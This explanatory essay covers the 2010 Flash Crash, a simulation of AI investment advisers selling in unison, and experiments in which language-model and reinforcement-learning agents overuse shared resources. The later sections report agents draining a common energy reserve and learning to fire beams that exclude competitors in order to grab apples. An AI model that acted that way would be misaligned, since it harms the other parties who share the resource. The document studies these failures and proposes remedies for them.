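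The intermediaries' limits on risk also mattered. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. While the price was falling on 6 May, longer-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, more than five times that amount. Other traders, mostly Opportunistic Traders, had to buy the rest. Shortly before the halt, the High Frequency Traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply again. On a normal day, selling 2,000 contracts would hardly have moved the price, but this was nearly twice the number that the remaining buyers were offering to take at 2:45:28.

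A firm has good reason to limit its holdings, since buying without limit in a falling market could easily bankrupt it. But the firm protects itself by selling contracts to another firm, which also has a limit.

The finding of an unchanged pattern has an important weakness, however, because the records contain only completed trades. They would not show a program cancelling its offers to buy as the price fell, and the disappearance of such offers was a large part of what went wrong. The study's agreement with the staff report is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the report relied partly on an early version of the study.

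### Was the large order to blame?

CME Group argued that the order was too small to matter. Its 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and the seller sold more than half of them while the market was rising. CME Group called both the orders and the way the seller entered them "legitimate and consistent with market practices".

These figures are probably right, but I would not measure the order against volume. If each contract changes hands several times, volume rises and the seller's share of it shrinks, but every contract sold must still end up with a buyer who will keep it. The order was more than twelve times the 6,000 contracts that intermediaries were prepared to hold.

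The point about timing is harder to answer. The program sold about 40,000 contracts after the halt, more than before it, and the price rose. So selling at this scale was not enough to crash the market by itself, and the state of the order book must have mattered a great deal. CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash, but CME Group runs that market and is not a neutral party.

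The 9% rule looks like a poor design even if the software worked perfectly. It used volume as a proxy for the market's capacity to absorb sales. This is reasonable on most days, when a busy market has plenty of buyers, but on 6 May volume soared while offers to buy disappeared. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy fails under unusual conditions. A cap of 1,000 contracts a minute would have spread the order over at least 75 minutes, regardless of volume. A minimum price would also have helped, but the fund was selling as a hedge, and if the market had kept falling below the minimum, the fund would have been left without protection when it most needed it.

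In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) place more weight on the connections between markets. A large seller of E-minis can normally reach buyers in other markets indirectly, because arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell the equivalent shares or funds there. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. Menkveld and Yueshen found what they call suggestive evidence of such a breakdown. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they report that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash.

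On this account, the same order might have caused little trouble in a well-connected market. The breakdown was also extremely expensive for the seller, which makes the crash a case of accidental steering in Manheim's sense. The fund was trying to protect its clients' money, but its program sold at prices that other traders' combined reactions had pushed far down.

### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

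One trader that day, Navinder Singh Sarao, was dishonest. Trading from his home in west London, he practised spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted to doing this for several years to mislead other traders about supply and demand.

One of Sarao's programs typically placed five large sell orders at successive prices slightly above the best price on offer. It moved the orders with the market, usually in under half a second, so that nobody was likely to accept them. Traders who saw the orders might expect heavy selling and lower their own prices, and Sarao could then buy at the lower prices. He used this program about 14 times on 6 May, and while it was active its orders made up on average over 20% of the sell side of the order book. His four main techniques earned him at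 least $12.8 million over the whole period.

He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to one count of spoofing, for his trading on a morning in March 2014. In his plea he also admitted his trading on 6 May 2010, but not that it caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail and had helped the government find other market cheats.

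Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Unlike Kirilenko and colleagues, they had the E-mini order book, including offers that never led to a trade. The sell side became much heavier in the hour before the crash, which fits Sarao's conduct, but only at prices some distance from the current one. In their data, such distant orders had little or no relationship with later price movements. A large sell order in an already unsettled market was enough to explain the crash.

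Sarao used the layering program about 3,650 times, including on each of the two days before the crash, without anything comparable happening. His orders were therefore not sufficient to cause the crash, though they may have contributed to it. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs were watching for sell orders far from the market price and withdrew because of them. The owners of those programs have never published how they worked.

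The crash is an imperfect example of sensible objectives producing a bad result. But deception does not seem to have been necessary for it, and the agents that mattered most were probably trying to hedge, avoid risk or earn a margin.

### Why a five-second pause worked

In the last second before the halt, stop orders created a small feedback loop. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, and investors use it to limit their losses. If many investors do so, however, the sale from one order can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

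*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), by CME Group's then chief executive, describes the E-mini's fall just before the halt. The contract was trading slightly below 1,070 index points when several sellers took it down to 1,062. This triggered a stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,060.25 and triggered others, until it reached 1,059. Another stop order for 150 contracts then pushed the price to 1,056, where more stop orders would have followed. The fall from 1,062 to 1,056 took five milliseconds and involved about 400 contracts. On a calmer day, an order that size might have moved the price by a fraction of a point.

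CME had a circuit breaker called Stop Logic, a rule that automatically halted trading if stop orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six points. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry out any trades. It then restarted the market with an auction that set a single opening price from the waiting orders.

The halt temporarily cut the loop's gain to zero, because trades trigger stop orders and there were no trades. It lasted five seconds, a thousand times as long as the final six-point fall, which gave other programs ample time to submit offers to buy. The auction also helped by matching waiting buyers and sellers all at once, whereas before the halt each sale had taken whatever offer was left. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price climbed to 1,097 within three minutes.

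A pause like this helps when buyers exist but can't respond as fast as prices are falling. It would help much less if bad news had made the shares worth less, because the sellers would still be there after five seconds. After the pause, the fund kept selling under the same 9% rule, but enough buyers had arrived to absorb the sales.

Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the halt alone caused the recovery. They found that the public feed of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been falling behind since roughly the start of the crash, so traders were seeing increasingly stale prices. Shortly after the halt, once the delay had reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label late trades as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again, in which case the halt was at most one necessary part of the recovery. Aldrich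 and colleagues describe this idea as preliminary.

### Closing the gaps between exchanges

Accenture's shares are an example of how a circuit breaker can fail. According to Donohue, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them at 2:46:10, but other venues had no matching rule. He believes that orders went to those venues instead, where there were fewer buyers. The price fell to one cent at 2:47:54.

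After the 1987 crash, exchanges had introduced a rule to halt trading across the whole stock market. But at that time of day the rule required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow had fallen slightly less than 10%.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual stocks in the S&P 500. If a stock's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, its main exchange would pause trading in it for five minutes, and every other venue had to do the same.

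The SEC also dealt with one-cent trades. Stock market makers who were required to quote prices could comply with stub quotes, absurd prices they never expected anyone to accept. This was ordinary specification gaming, and it became dangerous only when all the better offers had gone. WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes* reported that market makers had to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best national price from 6 December 2010.

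A later system, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades far from the current price instead of reacting after they happen. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that each stock has a price band around a recent reference price. If the best offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, a 15-second countdown begins. Unless a buyer accepts the offer or the seller withdraws it in that time, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The same rule applies when the best offer to buy rises to the top of the band.

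CME still briefly halts its futures markets when prices move too far too fast, under a rule called Velocity Logic (Databento, *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands*, 2025).

These measures add new interactions. Donohue warned in 2010 that pausing several large stocks at different times would leave the S&P 500 index partly based on old prices. Firms that use index futures to hedge their market making would then find it harder to measure their risk, and might offer to buy less. Because the disappearance of such offers had made the crash so steep, he wanted regulators to coordinate the pauses for stocks, funds and futures.

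## AI investment advisers that sell at the same time

The high-frequency traders of 2010 were reacting to each other's trades, but investors who don't react to each other can also push prices down together if they apply the same rule to the same prices. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage many clients' savings and run on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. An agent that cuts a client's risk in a falling market is doing its job, but many agents doing so on the same day can cause harm.

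### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The closest precedent is portfolio insurance, a formula that American institutions used in the 1980s to limit their losses. In a simple version, a fund has $100 million, doesn't want to end up with less than $80 million, and holds shares worth three times the difference, which is $60 million, with the other $40 million in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the difference shrinks to $14 million. Three times that is $42 million, but the fund still has $54 million in shares, so it sells $12 million worth. If prices keep falling, it keeps selling, and by the time it is down to $80 million it should have so few shares left that it can lose little more.

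The formula works for a fund that can sell at roughly the current price. But selling pushes prices down, and lower prices make every fund that uses the formula sell again. The loop gain, which is the size of each further fall relative to the one before it, depends on how much of the market follows the formula. With a gain of 0.4, an initial fall of 10% grows to about 17%. If twice as much money follows the formula, the gain is 0.8 and the same initial fall grows to 50%.

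In October 1987, institutions were managing $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance formulas, and a handful of them did much of the selling when American share prices fell by more than 20% in one day. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused, but it shows how a rule that is prudent for one fund can be destabilising when many follow it, even if the funds don't know about each other.

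### One day in the simulation

Kohli's agents invest in 20 large American companies. On each trading day, every agent goes through up to four steps:

1. It forms a view of how each share will do. The view combines a reading of the news common to all foundation models, an interpretation specific to its own model, and something particular to the client. The agent also expects recent price trends to continue.
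2. It adjusts the client's allocation, holding more of the shares it likes and less of the others. It does this only on days when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a day without any market movement, and 40% after a movement of twice the usual size.
3. It runs a risk check, whether or not the client has been in touch. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them hold fewer shares when prices swing more widely. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves the client's holdings after a loss of 15% from their peak.
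4. It trades, normally on the same day, to bring the client's holdings into line.

The agents' trades move prices, and the next day's risk check uses those prices. Suppose shares have been moving by about 1% a day, which corresponds to a volatility of 16% a year. The agents update their estimate by giving the latest day's squared movement a weight of 6% and the old estimate 94%. After a 5% fall, the estimate becomes

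$$\sqrt{0.94 \times 1^2 + 0.06 \times 5^2} \approx 1.56\% \text{ a day}$$

or about 25% a year. The volatility targets start to require sales at around 20%, so the agents that have one cut their clients' holdings to 20/25, or 80%, of the normal level. A client with 60% of their savings in shares goes down to 48%. These sales lower prices further, which raises the next estimate of volatility and also brings some clients closer to the 15% loss that triggers the drawdown control.

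### Why a million clients count as two

An economy with a million investors sounds diverse, but much of that diversity disappears if they take advice from the same few models. Reliance by many agents on the same or similar models, data or rules is called monoculture. One way to measure it is the effective number of independent decision-makers:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' views. The effective number is N if ρ is 0, when the agents' views are independent, and 1 if ρ is 1, when their views are all the same.

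Kohli's assumptions imply that ρ, the average correlation between two clients' views, is about 0.494. The correlation is 0.6 for two clients of the same model, because 40% of the variation in a view is particular to the client, and 0.288 for clients of different models, because the models partly agree. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of the world's AI chatbot use, so two clients picked at random would have the same provider 66% of the time. The average is then 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.288.

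| Clients | Effective number, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.494 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 2.02 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, and with ρ at 0.494 it nearly reaches that limit after a hundred clients. Later clients add money but almost no independent judgement. If each client's wish to buy or sell a share typically varies by 1 unit, the average over a million independent clients varies by 0.001. With ρ at 0.494 the average varies by 0.70, so individual mistakes mostly don't cancel.

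Adding more providers has a limited effect. Even if every client had a different provider, the effective number would rise only to 3.5, because different models tend to respond to the same news in similar ways.

### Larger losses, but not because of shared opinions

To measure the harm, Kohli isolates the part of each market movement that the agents cause and finds the five-day fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This loss is 1.41% when agents manage 5% of the market and 2.16% when they manage 15%. It grows more slowly than the agents' share because in the model, as in much research on trading, selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far.

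The baseline is a periodic robo-adviser, an older kind of automated service. It uses the same views as the AI agents but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days, and checks risk only at those reviews. Tail losses under the AI agents were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large, depending on how much of the market the agents managed. At a 5% share, the estimate is 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 2.6.

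When ten equally large providers replaced the real market shares, the tail loss changed by just 0.2%, well within the margin of error. This suggests that the monoculture, with effectively two decision-makers, contributes little to the tail loss.

When AI advisers change their opinions about shares, clients mostly move money from one share to another. Suppose the dominant model downgrades airlines and upgrades banks. A million clients sell airline shares and buy bank shares, which may move both prices a lot but hardly changes the market as a whole. For the whole market to fall, many clients have to sell shares for cash at once. The risk check makes them do this, even if their agents rate every company differently.

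The volatility targets are also more alike than they look. A client with 60% of their money in shares has a target of 12% a year, and a cautious client with 30% in shares has a target of 6%. The cautious client's portfolio moves half as much, so both portfolios reach their targets when market volatility is about 20%. All these clients therefore sell on the same day, even though the agents have tailored the rule to each one.

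The feedback loop seems to contribute little. In a harsher version of the model, where every agent had automated risk rules and agents managed 20% of the market, the estimated loop gain was 0.06. That would make an initial fall about 6% larger, compared with the fivefold increase in the portfolio insurance example. The damage in the simulation comes mainly from agents selling at the same time, rather than from agents responding to each other's sales.

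Shared opinions can still bring down the market if the agents all expect everything to fall. In another experiment, Kohli fed false bad news to the models for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the news reached only the dominant provider, whose model served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. Using several providers therefore helps against one faulty or hacked model, but having ten made no difference when the same false news reached all of them.

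### Spreading out the sales

Since the problem is simultaneous selling, the effective remedies make agents sell at different times or limit how much they sell together.

| Measure | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Vary the risk rules between agents | −52% |
| Limit agents' combined trading | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

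When the agents' orders reach 20% of a day's normal volume, the limit on combined trading caps them at 10%. The limit was active on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures. Varying the rules alone achieves most of the reduction.

The best measure depends on the rule. If every agent has a volatility target, varying the rules reduces the tail loss by 65%, and spreading out trades reduces it by 19%. If every agent has a drawdown control instead, spreading out trades reduces the loss by 34%, while varying the rules has no clear effect. The drawdown controls already trigger at different times. A client with 90% in shares has lost 15% when the market is down about 17%, but a client with 45% in shares loses that much only when the market falls by a third.

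Making the agents' opinions more varied is no substitute. Adding random noise to their views made the agents trade far more, cost clients up to 2.26% a year, and increased the tail loss by up to 12%.

The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients. But Kohli tests them with every agent taking part. If all the other advisers spread their sales over five days, an adviser that sells everything on the first day gets a better price for its clients. So advisers may not adopt the slower schedule voluntarily, even if they would all prefer everyone to use it. This inefficient equilibrium is a problem in addition to the correlated action, and a regulator would probably have to make the schedule compulsory.

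### How much weight the simulation can bear

Kohli, an independent researcher working alone, calibrated the simulation by choosing inputs to match measurements where these exist, such as 33 years of share returns and the providers' market shares. This makes the inputs more realistic, but it doesn't test the results. There is no data to test them against, because AI advisers don't yet trade at this scale.

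The exact tail-loss figures are not very reliable, because with apparently the same settings the loss was 1.41% in one set of three runs and 1.95% in another set of four. The benefit of the combined measures was steadier, staying between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative assumptions about the market and the agents.

A larger problem is that the simulated agents follow equations and are not language models. Kohli decided each agent's risk rules in advance. The finding that rules matter more than opinions depends on keeping the two separate. If real agents choose their own risk rules, or write the code that applies them, clients of the same model may well end up with the same rule. Using several providers might then reduce market-wide selling after all.

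The model also represents the other investors only as a formula for how far prices move. Real traders might notice the agents' selling and buy from them, which would soften the fall, or they might sell first and make it worse. In one variant, buyers and sellers withdrew more sharply when the market was under stress. One of three simulated markets then collapsed, with the price effect of the agents' trades growing without limit, so it isn't safe to assume that the loop gain is small in every market.

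Kohli also replayed the share returns of seven past crises with the agents added. With a 10% share of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of almost 40%, by another 8.6 percentage points. The three measures together reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points. In 2008 the agents did not make the low point any lower. They sold early in a decline that lasted many months and bought again before it ended. If the model is right, the agents are dangerous mainly in fast crashes.

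### What the Bank of England is considering

Central bankers have become more worried about this kind of problem. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though herding was a potential one. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

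The whole committee discussed the risk that month. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises the committee's assessment that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. The committee thought this could happen even if each system worked as intended.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need new safeguards against a meltdown caused by faulty AI. Her examples were kill switches and circuit breakers, which would restrict or halt trading across the whole market. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls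 for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Halts would be poorly suited to the harm in Kohli's model. None of the agents is faulty. The simulations also already include a market-wide halt, but it applies only after a 7% fall in one day, and the agents' own selling pushes the market down by more than about 2% in only one five-day period in a hundred. A halt could give other investors time to arrive, as it may have done in 2010, but the agents would still try to sell when trading resumed, because a pause doesn't change a volatility estimate based on several weeks of prices. A limit on the agents' combined orders would take effect earlier and leave everyone else free to trade.

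The Bank is running its own simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. The simulations could help settle whether such agents choose the same risk rules without being told to, a question Kohli's equations cannot settle.

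Breeden said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents for sensitive actions such as executing trades, or planned to within a year. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

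This is good evidence that a crash caused by autonomous AI traders is not imminent in Britain. It is weaker evidence about private investors, who are the clients in Kohli's scenario. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Most of these users probably still place their own orders, and asking a chatbot about a share doesn't set up an automatic rule to sell it overnight. The scenario becomes realistic only if people also let AI place their orders.

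The 2% figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because agents don't need much autonomy to sell at the same time. In the same survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within predefined rules, though mostly not by trading. A volatility target is one such rule. Investors already have up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility in some form, and most of these strategies need no AI. Agents with the same target and no freedom to depart from it would all sell on the same day.

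## Language-model agents that drain a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested real language models, whereas Kohli represented advisers with equations. Four copies of one model drew electricity from a shared reserve, and each had to keep its own service running. When the reserve could refill as fast as they needed, they sustained it. When it refilled somewhat too slowly, they ran it down and later didn't have enough electricity.

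### Hardin's herdsmen and Ostrom's reply

The reserve is a common-pool resource, meaning that many can draw on it and each withdrawal reduces what is left for the others. The best-known argument about such resources, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), describes herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing.

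Hardin concluded that freedom to use a commons ruins everyone who shares it. Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but costs the group $300 in lost grazing. The owner bears only $30 of that cost, so he gains $70. If all ten add a cow, each earns $100 and loses $300. But a herdsman who then removes only his own cow would be $70 worse off, so the overgrazed pasture is an equilibrium.

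Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues replied that ruin is not inevitable. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise this work, communities can sustain shared resources by monitoring use, penalising overuse in graduated steps, and making rules at several levels. Hardin himself later used narrower wording, writing in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. That is compatible with Ostrom's findings. The question is then whether a particular group has the means to manage its resource, and the agents in the energy experiment had almost none.

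### Renewal is fastest when the stock is half full

The experiment borrows a rule from fisheries. In each round the stock grows by

$$\text{growth} = rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where S is the stock, K is the capacity and r is the renewal rate. A small fish population produces few young, and a full lake has no room for more, so growth is close to zero at both ends. In between, growth depends on S times (K − S). Those two numbers always add up to K, so their product is largest when they are equal, at S = K/2. Growth is then r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4.

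With a capacity of 60 kWh and r = 2/3, renewal peaks at 10 kWh a round. The following table compares a group that takes 9 kWh every round with one that takes 11 kWh, both starting with a half-full reserve.

| After round | Taking 9 kWh | Taking 11 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 24.6 |
| 10 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| 13 | 38.5 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 38.7 | 0 |

With withdrawals of 9 kWh per round, the reserve rises and settles at about 39.5 kWh. With withdrawals of 11 kWh, it loses only 1 kWh in the first round, but below the halfway point every loss also reduces the next round's renewal. By the end of round 8 the reserve is down to 20.1 kWh and renews by only 8.9 kWh, so cutting withdrawals to 9 kWh, which was safe at the start, would no longer save it.

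### Four copies of one model

Each of the four agents managed one customer's electricity. Each customer had 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, a shortfall of 2.75 kWh per customer and 11 kWh in total every round. By day, an agent divided its surplus between its own battery and the shared reserve. At night, it could switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. It then used its battery and could ask the reserve for the rest. If the requests exceeded what the reserve held, every agent received the same fraction of its request, and expensive power from the grid made up the difference. Heavy use also wore down the reserve's capacity.

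Each agent had instructions to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that draining the reserve "lowers its future capacity for everyone, including you", but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had done, and they did not know that a run had 24 rounds. They based each decision only on the current readings.

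Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and xAI's Grok-4.3, with four copies of the same model in each run. They kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only the renewal rate, with ten runs per model in each condition. Their main measure is the reserve gap, the average shortfall at the end of each night below the half-full level, where the reserve renews fastest. A gap of 0.5 means that the reserve held half that amount on average.

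| Demand ÷ peak renewal | Peak renewal (kWh) | Gap, GPT | Gap, Gemini | Gap, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Depletion begins as soon as demand exceeds peak renewal. For each model, every run with a demand-to-peak-renewal ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run with a ratio of 1.0. The prompt, demand and starting level were the same in all runs, so these models do not simply drain any reserve they are given.

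At the highest scarcity, the agents' requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal. Agents that asked for everything they were short of would have reached 1.2. The average hides a wide range, though, from 1.04 for GPT and 1.11 for Grok to 1.48 for Gemini. GPT's agents therefore did most of the holding back that was necessary, and still emptied the reserve in all ten runs. (The figures count requests only and ignore what agents had put into the reserve, so they are not an exact measure of the drain.)

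To avoid depleting the reserve, the four agents only had to manage with 1.83 kWh less per round, or slightly more with wear on the reserve included. That is about 0.46 kWh each, and each agent had 3 kWh that it could switch off. An agent asking for 2.75 kWh that its customer needs is doing its job, so no single request looks harmful, and the depletion is a system-level failure.

### Later costs for the same agents

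At the highest scarcity, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs. On average, this first happened in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. Agents made 93% to 99% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run. These purchases totalled 17 kWh for GPT, 28 for Grok and 40 for Gemini, compared with 1.3, 0.5 and 6.5 when demand equalled peak renewal. The reserve also lost 5 to 7 kWh of its 60 kWh capacity. These totals leave out the demand that agents switched off, so they understate the loss.

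In a rough calculation that starts from a half-full reserve and ignores wear and private batteries, a group that never holds back has all the power it needs for nine rounds but falls about 162 kWh short over 24 rounds. A group that limits its use to peak renewal from the start falls 44 kWh short in total.

An empty reserve also stays empty until someone puts energy in, because the growth formula gives zero when S is zero. An overloaded Wi-Fi channel, by contrast, works normally again once the crowd has gone. Under the growth formula, a contribution of 5 kWh would grow to more than 30 kWh in five rounds if no one drew on it. But an agent that contributes 5 kWh by day cannot stop the other three from drawing on it that night, and the reserve did not recover in these runs.

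### Would selfish optimisers have drained it?

Hardin argued that the herdsmen ruin the pasture because each acts rationally. The energy experiment can test this explanation, because an agent that will need the reserve later has a selfish reason to preserve it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what two kinds of optimiser would do with the same reserve and the same choices. Both count a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off. In the social-planner benchmark, one planner picks a single policy for all four agents to minimise their combined loss. In the open-access benchmark, each agent minimises only its own loss, given what the others do, and the calculation searches for an equilibrium.

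The answer depends on the discount factor, which is the weight of a loss next round relative to the same loss now. With a factor of 0.95, a loss ten rounds away counts for 60% of a loss today. With 0.90 it counts for 35%. The planner preserves the reserve at every discount factor tested. The selfish optimisers preserve it only if they care enough about the future:

| Discount factor | Open-access gap, ratio 1.1 | Open-access gap, ratio 1.2 |
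|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94, 0.95 and 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

A simplified version of the benchmark shows why selfish agents would hold back. The reserve starts half full at the highest scarcity, again without wear or private batteries. Three agents each switch off 0.46 kWh a night, and the fourth has to decide whether to do the same. If it refuses, the reserve runs out in round 22, and from then on the fourth agent is 2.75 kWh short every night, six times what it had avoided switching off. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses 9.2 discounted kilowatt-hours by holding back forever and 18.5 by refusing. With 0.90, it loses 4.6 by holding back and 2.9 by refusing, so refusing is the better choice for it. The two losses are equal at a discount factor of about 0.92, close to where the full benchmark changes.

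Grok's gaps of 0.355 and 0.576 almost match the open-access results for a discount factor of 0.90. Gemini's gaps lie between the results for 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's between those for 0.91 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore say the agents behave like impatient optimisers, but stress that this describes the reserve's path and does not estimate any discount factor inside the models.

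This counts against the view that self-interest alone destroys a commons, since patient selfish agents could have preserved this one without an enforcer. The language models may still have acted rationally, because nobody told them how much the future should count or how long the run would last. An agent that sees a 10% chance each round that the run will end expects ten rounds and should use a discount factor of 0.90, while one that sees a 5% chance expects twenty and should use 0.95. Both guesses are reasonable. The benchmark is also only an approximate equilibrium among agents with fixed habits, and there may be others. An agent that expects the other three to drain the reserve might do best to take its share before the reserve runs out.

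The agents may also have misunderstood how the reserve renews. The prompt described renewal as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This holds only while the reserve is more than half full. Below that, a lower reserve refills more slowly. An agent that took the description literally would expect a nearly empty reserve to refill quickly. The readings included the expected inflow for the current round, but without a record of earlier rounds an agent could not see that it was falling. The optimisers, in contrast, used the exact formula. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that limited planning, partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same result.

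Two further tests make impatience a less convincing explanation. In the first, the models had more room to reason at the highest scarcity. Gemini's gap dropped from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's did not improve, so the prompt evidently contained enough information for Gemini to do much better. In the second test, the reserve renewed quickly but demand rose to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, far above the 0.193 that the selfish optimisers produce even at 0.90. One fixed degree of impatience does not fit both conditions.

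If the agents really were short-sighted, their behaviour would complicate a proposal by some AI safety researchers to build systems that optimise only over short periods. Such systems have less opportunity to game their objectives through a long chain of steps, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that a group of them could still do long-term damage to anything they share.

The experiment used only one prompt and no mixed groups, and two of the three models are smaller, cheaper members of their families. Real batteries do not replenish themselves as fish stocks do, so the results apply more to common-pool resources in general than to electricity.

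### Agents that learn by trial and error

Language models start such a task with what they learned from human writing. The agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) started with no prior knowledge and learned from rewards for collecting apples in a simple video game. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area picked bare stays bare until the game restarts.

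For the first 900 games or so, the agents wandered clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map of apples. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. A lone agent on a small map had learned to harvest sustainably, so the overharvesting came from sharing the map with other agents.

After about 1,500 games the harvest recovered because agents had learned to fire a beam at competitors, which removed them from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the apples lasted. The beam served more to exclude competitors than to punish overuse, since agents fired it to get more apples for themselves. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it took over a territory and harvested sustainably inside it. On maps that made such exclusion easier, the harvest was less equal.

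### GovSim and the value of talking

The direct predecessor of the energy experiment is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) in which language models can discuss what they are doing. Five copies of a model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

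Each agent can take 10 tons of fish a month from a full lake forever. If each takes 12, 40 tons are left, which grow back to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20, which grow back to 40, and in the third month there are not enough fish for each agent to take 12 tons.

Most of the fifteen models Piatti and colleagues tested never sustained the resource for the full twelve months, and many ruined it in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full year in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. In most discussions, the agents settled on a voluntary quota at or below the sustainable catch. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, the more successful models overused the resource by about 22% more.

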